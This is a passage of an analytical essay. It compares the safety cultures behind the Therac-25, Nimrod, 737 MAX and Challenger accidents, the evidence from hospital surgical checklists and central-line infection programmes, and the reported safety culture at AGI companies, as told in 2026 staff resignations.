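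The established safeguards still catch some problems. In October 2026 the NRC warned Holtec, which was racing to restart the Palisades plant in Michigan, about a "chilled work environment" that made staff hesitant. According to *Fall, fuel rod mishap and failed exams plague US nuclear revival effort* (2026), nuclear-news' repost of a Financial Times article, a contractor had fallen into a reactor cavity and a bundle of fuel rods had nearly tipped over.

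## What happened where the methods were used without the culture?

Engineers had analysed the hazards of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, Britain's Nimrod aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX before the accidents they are known for. In each case, someone also saw a warning sign in time.

### Therac-25: a fault tree without the software

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold the Therac-25 to hospitals in the US and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, some of them fatal.

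The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it needed a beam about 100 times as strong, and a turntable had to move a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the concentrated beam could hit the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

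*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, because nobody officially investigated them. In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine with a fault tree. Its analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained, so they counted only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances. Without justifying either figure, they put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at one in 250 million.

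This was partly due to inexperience. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* notes that even several years later there were few published examples of software safety analysis. The fault tree alone is therefore weak evidence of a bad culture, much weaker than the way AECL handled reports of injuries.

| When and where | What AECL heard | How AECL responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1985, Georgia | A hospital physicist asked whether the machine could deliver a beam without spreading it | Replied three days later that it could not |
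| July 1985, Ontario | A clinic suspected an overdose | Blamed a switch that senses the turntable's position, and modified it |
| November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator | The regulator wanted certain faults to end a treatment, and an independent check of the turntable | Let operators resume three times instead of five, and added no independent check |
| January 1986, Yakima, Washington | A hospital reported a suspicious injury | Replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there were apparently no similar cases |
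| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | A hospital reported another suspicious injury | Told the hospital's physicist, by his account, that it knew of no overdoses |

By the time AECL replied to Yakima, it had investigated the Ontario case and the patient in Georgia had sued.

After modifying the switch, AECL told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. But it had not been able to reproduce the fault, and it told the FDA that it could only suspect the cause. The first two overdoses had come less than two months apart. At one every two months, a 100,000-fold improvement would mean about 17,000 years between overdoses, but the next one came about three months after the modification.

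Leveson suggests in a later account, *Medical Devices*, that AECL may have multiplied the switch's failure rate by those of the other interlocks, as if they were independent. That calculation would leave out the software, which was probably the real cause.

The number itself caused harm because hospital staff trusted it. A physicist at Yakima later wrote that the staff had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned after such an improvement, so they looked for other explanations. They even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched her burns.

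### Nimrod: the hazard was on the list

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

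Haddon-Cave traced the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. He thought the best chance to catch it came between 2001 and 2005, when the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared a safety case. This took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the report quoted by the London Review of Books.

BAE's engineers listed the risk of fire from the duct as Hazard H73, but they never assessed it properly. They handed over their work in 2004 with 40% of the hazards left "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately concealed from its customer how much work was unfinished. BAE responded to the report by saying the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

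The ministry's project team could have found the gap by reading BAE's reports carefully. Instead it accepted the work and later rated H73 "tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader told the inquest an explosion in that part of the aircraft should have been rated higher than "improbable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that almost everybody involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as a formality. In November 2004, while the safety case was unfinished, a duct of the same kind burst on another Nimrod, but they still did not look at the hazard again.

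The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base were the people best placed to question its safety case. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, none of them helped to write it, and very few had heard of it.

Pressure to cut costs mattered too. The ministry had told its logistics organisation to cut costs by 20% in five years, and *The Nimrod Review* recounts that a team reviewing the aircraft's airworthiness had warned in 1998 about low staffing and declining experience. Haddon-Cave nevertheless rejected the charge that the ministry did not care about safety, and blamed its structure, culture and procedures instead.

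### Boeing 737 MAX: the wrong class of hazard

Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each of two aircraft repeatedly triggered MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and they classed this failure in normal flight as "major". US rules allow a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight-hours, which is 10,000 times more often than the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures.

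The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the unwanted movement. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to it in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement and would also set off several other cockpit alarms.

Boeing had evidence against its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, a result Boeing recorded as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In 2016 Boeing's engineers roughly quadrupled how far one MCAS activation could move the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, but the classification stayed the same.

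Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee published, 39% of the respondents who did certification work perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

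Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing also cited the software's successful use on a military tanker as sufficient evidence of safety, although the 737 MAX version had important differences.

Congress later required an independent expert panel to examine safety at Boeing. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents, interviewed over 250 people, and reported in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Some employees did not know how to use the company's reporting systems. Boeing had reorganised the unit that does the FAA's work to protect its engineers from interference, but managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoffs.

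The panel worked about five years after the crashes, so it could not establish what the culture was like when engineers classified the hazard. The 2016 survey is better evidence of that. The panel's findings suggest that a company can suffer two disasters, rewrite its procedures and still have employees who are afraid to report problems.

### Getting used to warnings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. It means that people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad has followed yet.

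The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. Gas had damaged the same kind of seal on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely, and NASA came to regard some damage as acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because the seals might not work in unusually cold weather. NASA managers resisted, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

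The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, objected that NASA had taken its successful flights as evidence of safety. According to *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer, Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000, while engineers put it at one in 100.

The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident could not settle this disagreement, because such a record was likely under either estimate. If the risk was one in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79% (0.99²⁴). If it was one in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. The damaged seals were much better evidence, since they showed that the boosters were not working as designed. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or one in 67.5.

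The same thing happened on the Nimrod, where people had got used to fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and in hospitals with a Therac-25. Leveson and Turner report that one clinic's machine stopped with a dose fault about 40 times on some days. The faults had usually been harmless, so operators pressed a key to continue. At Tyler in March 1986, a powerful beam overwhelmed the machine's radiation detector, and the screen showed that the patient had received far too small a dose. The operator pressed the key. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to fetch help when the second dose hit him.

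Her reaction was reasonable, since she had been told in training that there were too many safety mechanisms for an overdose to be likely. Challenger's engineers, in contrast, understood the danger and reported it, which is the first part of a safety culture, but they didn't have the authority to stop the launch.

### How a document can make things worse

Critics of safety cases generalize from such accidents. They argue that a person whose job is to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. Managers see a thick document and assume somebody has done the work. They are then less likely to take a later warning seriously, because they already have a document that contradicts it.

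In *The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) says she thinks most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect, and she blames confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. In testimony that the MIT Energy Initiative published as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which staff argue at length that a system is safe and spend little time making it safer. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her objections echo those of Haddon-Cave, who complained that consultants padded reports to justify their invoices and that diagrams several yards long gave readers false comfort through their complexity.

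The three cases support this argument to different degrees. The Nimrod would presumably have kept flying if nobody had written a safety case, so the main harm was a wasted opportunity. At Boeing, the classification allowed a dangerous function to meet a weaker standard. The Yakima case supports the argument most clearly. Hospital staff there discounted a patient's injury partly because of a number from AECL's analysis, and they might have been more suspicious if AECL had sent them no analysis.

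Even a good analysis can end in false assurance. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's own risk staff ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates rose, the bank collapsed.

Ordinary audits may not catch this. Haddon-Cave recalls that a public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. One witness said that auditors tended to follow the paperwork instead of checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

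### Why nobody can install a culture

*Unsafe at any AUC* warns against treating "get a safety culture first" as a simple instruction to companies. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs on a test.

Kroll and colleagues, citing the sociologist Susan Silbey, argue that culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power, though engineers often treat it like an operating system they can install. A company might, for example, appoint an official critic to its release committee, but experiments on group decisions have found that an assigned devil's advocate has limited effect if the others regard the criticism as a formality. The critic also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

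They apply the same reasoning to documents. Records of how a company built and tested an AI model can help if staff use them to work through design choices, releases and incidents. They reject the idea of a document as a "talisman" whose existence proves that safety processes work, and they think researchers still have to test whether popular forms of AI documentation reduce risk.

"Get the culture first" is not very useful advice if culture cannot be installed, but Kroll and colleagues think leaders can change the conditions in which it grows, especially by making commitments before they face a difficult decision. Their main example is the error budget, which reliability engineers at Google and other technology companies use to limit how often a service may fail.

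If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has failed for that long, the company stops launching new features until reliability recovers. Its leaders agree to this rule before they know which launch it will delay. They can usually override it, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

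An AGI company could similarly decide, before testing a model, which results would halt its release. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. An error budget accepts some failures, whereas safety engineers try to avoid defined losses altogether. Error budgets also work because frequent outages hurt the company itself. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that pressure will have to come from outside the company.

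The paper offers examples and reasoning but doesn't test whether any of these arrangements prevents accidents. Kroll and colleagues also reject the focus on catastrophic risk from hypothetical future AI, which many AGI companies worry about most. Their advice on organisations applies either way, because critics can't help prevent a catastrophe or a biased algorithm if the organisation ignores them.

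### What three disasters can prove

These cases are well known because they ended in disaster. Public inquiries don't examine organisations that had no accident. There may be many with similar failings, and others with a poor culture that avoided an accident because somebody drew a fault tree and fixed the problems it revealed.

Leveson has tried to compare industries more broadly, writing that some that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates" than others. Wilkinson, in *Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a "bold statement". The claim is hard to support because drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any system of regulation. The higher death rate in US waters than in European ones suggests the opposite, since British regulators have required safety cases offshore since the early 1990s and US regulators did not. But safety cases were only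 one of the differences between the two regions.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think confirmation bias is a credible danger in safety cases, but they reject objections that assume developers write the cases only at the end of a project.

The accidents also have explanations other than culture. Leveson and Turner found that the Therac-20 contained related software errors, but its mechanical interlocks kept them from injuring anyone. AECL could have prevented at least some of the overdoses by keeping those interlocks, even with the same managers and habits. A method designed for software, such as STPA, would also have prompted AECL's analysts to ask what would happen if the computer gave a wrong command.

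But a better analysis, such as STPA, would have helped only if AECL had acted on it. In late 1985 a consultant and the Canadian regulator each described the problem to AECL in writing and asked for an independent check of the turntable, but AECL did not install one. What happened from 1985 on had more to do with the organisation than with the ignorance that explains much of the 1983 fault tree.

All three organisations also had rules and someone responsible for enforcing them. The FDA apparently did not learn about the first Therac-25 injury until after the accidents in Tyler. Hospitals had no duty to report such injuries at the time. AECL did have that duty, but it had not followed up the warnings. The Ministry of Defence largely regulated itself, and Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness authority. The FAA relied on Boeing for information about MCAS. When a regulator depends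 on a company's own analysis, the same document can reassure both the regulator and the company's managers.

The cases can't show that an established regulator would make up for a poor safety culture, and they give no reason to think that AGI companies without such a regulator would do better.

### Was the analysis useless?

AECL later used much the same kind of analysis to make the Therac-25 safer. In May 1986, after the second accident in Tyler, the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it. The agency kept asking for more information and changes, and AECL revised its plan five times.

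The new analysis still had weaknesses. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, AECL assumed the same rate for every type of software failure, one every 10,000 hours. But this time the analysts included software in the fault tree, and an outside consultant inspected the most dangerous parts of the code.

The consultant found no errors that would stop the code from spreading the beam and selecting its energy correctly. But the code was so complex, and the time so short, that the inspection gave little confidence in it. AECL responded by adding interlocks that did not depend on the computer, among ten changes to the hardware.

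AECL thus got a much better result the second time with a similar method. In 1983 its analysts had left out what they could not measure, but five years later the company treated uncertainty about the software as a reason to add a barrier. There is little evidence that its culture had improved by then. The more obvious difference is that in February 1987 the FDA and Canada's health authorities had told hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and AECL needed their agreement before routine treatment could resume.

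Leveson's retrospective *The Therac-25*, published 30 years after the accidents, is less encouraging about the rest of the industry. She writes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them, so a software error could cause both the hazard and the failure of the backup meant to prevent it.

The Nimrod's safety case also left a useful record. Because BAE had numbered its hazards and marked their status, Haddon-Cave could show that hazard H73 was still open, trace who had approved the work, and identify what each of them had failed to read. If the engineers had only discussed the risk in a meeting, he would have had much less evidence. Congressional investigators used Boeing's record of the test pilot's slow response in the same way.

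Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 he called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" to remind their writers to manage risk rather than assume safety. He also wanted them to be short and written inside the organisation, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He said in December 2009 that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. Britain's Military Aviation Authority still uses safety cases, and its manual, *MASSC*, now includes the Nimrod safety case as an example of what can go wrong.

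A record like this is most valuable when somebody with the power to act reads it before an accident. For the Nimrod and the 737 MAX, nobody with that power did. The FDA began examining the Therac-25 while hospitals were still using it, but correction took time, and AECL had just submitted the second revision of its correction plan when the machine overdosed its sixth patient in January 1987.

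## What happened when hospitals borrowed aviation's practices?

Hospitals have copied two practices from airline cockpits, where crews run through checklists at fixed moments and junior pilots learn to challenge the captain. Researchers counted deaths and infections before and after hospitals adopted them, so this evidence is closer to an experiment than studies of disasters are.

### A checklist in eight hospitals

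A team working with the World Health Organization (WHO) designed a 19-item surgical checklist that staff go through aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity, the planned operation and any allergies. Just before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps, and the team checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no sponge or needle is missing.

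In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a checklist at hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

At one of the poorer hospitals, the checklist could have helped by getting more patients their antibiotics at the right time. The share who did rose from 30% to 96%, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly because fewer wounds became infected. The improvement at one hospital in a rich country is harder to explain. Staff there were already carrying out all six of the tracked safety steps for 94% of patients, and this figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions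 and briefings may have helped people work together, or something other than the checklist may have caused the improvement.

One possible explanation is the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to perform better when they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the results. But each hospital had volunteered, had a local leader for the project, and knew that researchers were counting its complications. The study also had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist.

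### The same idea, by order

Governments promoted surgical checklists without waiting for more evidence. Four countries had already set up nationwide programmes when the results came out in January 2009, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. Nearly all of them adopted one within about two years, and most used a Canadian version.

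*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months after.

| | Eight volunteer hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
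| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant. The starting rates were lower partly because the cases were easier, with day surgery making up about 61% of the Ontario operations. Urbach and colleagues also counted complications from administrative records, which are less reliable than following each patient. Deaths are much harder to miscount, and the death rate among patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not significant either.

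### Three explanations for Ontario

Supporters of the checklist suspected that Ontario's staff had not properly used it. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but no outside observer produced those figures. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, an article in The Hospitalist, summarises an editorial about the study by the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because staff may be more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are already in more danger.

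Poor use of the checklist is a plausible explanation for the Ontario figures, but supporters could offer it for almost any disappointing result. And if hospitals use a checklist badly when a government orders them to use it, the figures are still a fair estimate of what such an order achieves.

Another possibility is that three months was too short for teams to get used to speaking up. But the eight volunteer hospitals began counting again in the first week of using the checklist, and their results still improved. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer periods and got similar results.

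The effect may never have been as large as the first study suggested. An earlier review of three before-and-after studies had put the reduction in deaths at 43%. The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they are strong evidence against a 43% reduction there but do not rule out a smaller one. Urbach and colleagues add that, apart from the WHO study, the studies that found large effects had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer checklist.

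Canadian doctors who had helped to introduce the checklist wrote in an article published by Longwoods that they were "troubled" by the study's methods and conclusions. One of them had travelled across Canada to help hospitals adopt it, so they knew the subject well but also had a stake in it. Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that nobody had yet tested the checklist in a randomised trial. The following year, Haugen and colleagues published a randomised trial from two Norwegian hospitals that found fewer complications with the checklist. Most likely, the checklist helps when teams use it properly, but ordering them to use it does not ensure that they will.

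### Michigan: nurses who could stop doctors

A Michigan programme on central lines gave junior staff more explicit authority. Central lines are tubes that doctors insert into a large vein, with the tip close to the heart, so that staff can give drugs and fluids. They can also let bacteria into the blood, and the resulting infections may have killed up to 28,000 intensive-care patients a year in the US.

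Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, analysed data from 103 intensive care units (ICUs), most of them in Michigan. The programme promoted five precautions that doctors already knew about:

- washing their hands
- covering the patient and themselves with sterile barriers
- cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine
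- avoiding the groin where possible
- removing lines that the patient no longer needed

The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. In a unit with ten lines in use every day, that would be a drop from about 28 infections a year to about five. The raw averages may overstate the improvement, because 48 of the units supplied no figures from before the programme. The reduction was still 66% in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals.

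The programme gave nurses a form of stop-work authority over doctors, in addition to the simple checklist that journalists often credited. A nurse watched each insertion, ticked off the precautions and, except in emergencies, stopped any doctor who skipped one.

*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) describes how the programme helped nurses use that authority. Some nurses feared that doctors would react angrily, so the programme's leaders encouraged senior doctors to ask nurses to challenge them. Strong evidence for the precautions also made it safer for a nurse to object, because she could point to an agreed rule instead of setting her own judgement against the doctor's. If a doctor still refused to stop, she could telephone the programme's leaders. No nurse did, but some told the leaders that threatening to call had worked. A few doctors called to complain that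 the programme was stirring up a revolution among nurses.

The units also became a community whose staff talked on regular conference calls and met every six months. Each hospital could compare its infection rate with the other hospitals' anonymised rates. When a unit failed to send its figures, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive and, if that did not work, asked the unit to leave, though no unit left.

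Dixon-Woods and colleagues developed this explanation after the programme had ended, and two of them had helped to run it. No independent observer had watched the units during the programme. Pronovost and colleagues did not measure how often staff followed the five precautions, and could not separate the effect of the precautions from that of the social changes. The explanation is therefore a well-informed theory about why the programme worked.

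The theory led Dixon-Woods and colleagues to warn against "cargo cult quality improvement". They took the image from a speech by Feynman about islanders who had seen aircraft bring goods during a war. After it ended, the islanders built runways and wooden headphones and waited for the aircraft to return. A hospital that copies only the checklist might be making the same mistake.

### England tries to match it

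England's programme, Matching Michigan, ran from April 2009 to March 2011 and included 196 adult intensive care units. The units joined in four successive groups, so researchers could compare those already in the programme with those still waiting.

In adult intensive care units, the average infection rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's rate. But *Matching Michigan* (Bion, Richardson and Hibbert, 2013) found that infections fell just as fast in units that had not yet joined the programme. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same rate. Without the staggered start, England's 60% reduction would probably have looked like another success for the programme.

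The programme may still have had an effect. The waiting units knew it was coming and may have started early. Hospitals in England were also already under heavy pressure to reduce infections. The government had made them report some infections since 2001, inspectors had gained new powers in 2006, and the main precautions had been national policy since 2007. A later paper, *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, adds that units varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections, so the exact rates are uncertain.

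The result in England also doesn't disprove the one in Michigan. In a later randomised trial in other hospitals, those using Michigan's programme improved faster than the general trend.

*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) examined what had happened inside the English units. The researchers spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 of their staff. The table compares the programme's main parts with those of the original.

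| Part of the programme | Michigan | England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical: the precautions | Arrived as a new checklist | Already familiar, and in use on every unit visited |
| Technical and social: the checklist during insertion | A nurse ticked off each step and could stop the doctor | Two of the 17 units consistently used it during insertion |
| Technical and social: counting infections | Infection-control staff from outside the unit did it | Each unit chose its own method |
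| Social: support from executives | Each unit had to recruit an executive | Eleven of the 17 units struggled to involve one |
| Social: contact between units | Regular calls, and meetings every six months | Two training events, then poorly attended online sessions |

Staff in 11 of the 17 units gave the programme little credit for what they did. In five, they thought it had boosted work already under way, and in one they thought it had transformed the unit. Many resented a government agency telling them to solve a problem they believed they had already solved. In one unit, somebody crossed out the programme's name on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

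Some of these units had good hygiene without the programme. The English record therefore suggests that an organisation's practices can improve before it has an enthusiastic, open culture. Many staff saw the government's earlier campaigns as harsh and coercive, yet most units had adopted the precautions by the time the programme began. However, the coercion also made staff suspicious of the new programme, including its promise to use their infection figures only for learning.

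Even where average hygiene was good, hierarchy could also make individual lapses hard to stop. A junior doctor told the researchers about inserting central lines "with just a pair of gloves" because one senior doctor insisted on doing it that way. A nurse with the authority that nurses had in Michigan could have objected.

### Can a practice create the culture it needs?

The one transformed unit is the best evidence here that a checklist can change a unit's culture. Earlier attempts to reduce infections there had largely failed. When staff began to collect figures for the programme, they were shocked to find that their infection rate was high. A young senior doctor then used the checklist to change how people treated one another. He chose experienced nurses as the first observers because they would feel more confident about interrupting. He and the other senior doctors let nurses observe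 them too, so that junior staff could see that the rules applied to everyone. The unit's infection rate fell to zero.

The programme did not have this effect everywhere. In some units, staff who saw a high infection rate dismissed the data as unreliable. Others took a low rate as proof that nothing needed to change, even when they had not counted infections carefully enough to know. In a few very hierarchical units, the data reinforced the existing hierarchy.

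According to Dixon-Woods and colleagues, the most important difference was probably whether the senior doctors and nurses agreed that the problem was real and the programme worth the effort. At least one senior doctor had to push for it, with allies among the senior nurses. In the five units where the programme boosted existing work, leaders used it to get resources and persuade reluctant colleagues. So a practice can change a culture, but it seems to need a few influential people who already want the change, even if they are a small minority at first.

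This evidence is limited. Researchers visited each unit only briefly and relied on staff to say what had caused a change. One transformation among 17 units shows that it can happen, but is too little evidence to estimate how often. Bion, who led the programme's clinical work, was also one of the researchers.

A practice is more likely to affect an organisation's culture if it gives junior people something specific to do in front of senior ones, such as stopping a doctor who has not washed their hands. Filling in a form alone doesn't train anyone to speak up. Organisations should also have someone observe whether people use the practice, because Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect compliance while results barely changed.

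### Where the comparison with AGI companies is weak

Hospitals repeat the same procedures thousands of times and can count patient outcomes, but Ontario's 215,711 operations were still too few to detect a modest benefit reliably. Researchers would need about 210,000 operations in each period, roughly twice as many as they had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth reduction in a death rate of 0.71%.

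An AGI company has far fewer chances to learn. If it released ten major models a year and each had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe (both figures are invented), a catastrophe would happen about once a century. If a new practice halved the risk, that would become about once every two centuries, and nobody could tell from the company's record whether the practice had worked.

Researchers had shown that chlorhexidine and sterile barriers reduce infections before Michigan's checklist included them. AGI companies have few safeguards with comparable evidence. A checklist also only reminds people of steps that somebody has already chosen, so the hospital studies are better evidence about keeping safeguards in use than about finding missing ones. Bow-tie analysis and STPA are meant to find the missing ones.

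Stopping work also costs a hospital much less than it would cost an AGI company. A nurse who sends a doctor back to wash their hands delays the procedure by a few minutes, and the hospital saves money if this prevents an infection. An employee who halts a model's release could cost the company weeks of sales, for a benefit that may never be visible. Some nurses needed a telephone number to call and the backing of senior doctors to enforce handwashing, so employees at an AGI company would presumably need considerably more protection.

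AGI companies could use Michigan's approach to count smaller, frequent events, such as tests that evaluators drop before a release or exemptions from security rules. Michigan's programme had an advantage because US hospitals already shared a definition of a catheter infection and employed infection-control staff who could count infections independently of the intensive care units. Pronovost and colleagues pointed out that most other areas of patient safety had nothing similar. An AGI company would first have to define a dropped test, then assign the counting to someone outside the team trying to meet the launch date.

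## What is known about the culture of AGI companies?

Outsiders can rarely watch an AGI company at work the way researchers watched English intensive care units. They have to judge its culture from what its staff say, how the company responds when something goes wrong, and whether it gives up time or money for safety. The company's actions are generally better evidence than what its staff say, because actions are harder to fake.

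### A safety writer leaves OpenAI

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI, published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the company's safety framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models.

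Robinson's main complaint is about speed. He wrote that his former colleagues "try to make good choices", but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not take enough care. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants, where one person's mistake should not be enough to cause a disaster. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

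According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article that translates parts of the essay, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or running a reactor without a meltdown. He added that staff were too busy sprinting to consider major changes, and concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the company. Kroll and colleagues also expect that outside pressure will be needed wherever safety conflicts with a company's interests.

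Robinson presumably did not know everyone at OpenAI. Suppose he knew the careers of 200 colleagues, chosen roughly at random. If 1% of employees had such experience, the chance that none of the 200 had it would be about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). If 3% had it, the chance would be about 0.2% (0.97²⁰⁰). His claim therefore does not prove that OpenAI employs no such people, but they are probably rare, at least among those he worked with. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many it employs.

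Hiring a few veterans of nuclear power would give OpenAI people who know how to run a hazard analysis and have seen what happens when managers ignore one, but it would not give the company the culture of a good nuclear plant.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to Constantin, OpenAI also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. None of this answers the claim about expertise. The statement about holding back models is more useful because outsiders can compare it with what OpenAI has done.

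### Those who left and those who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a month before Robinson's essay, after three years of research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused both of concentrating on beating each other. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure surrounding it, but did not call it fake.

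Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had made a milder complaint when he left in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his remark about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

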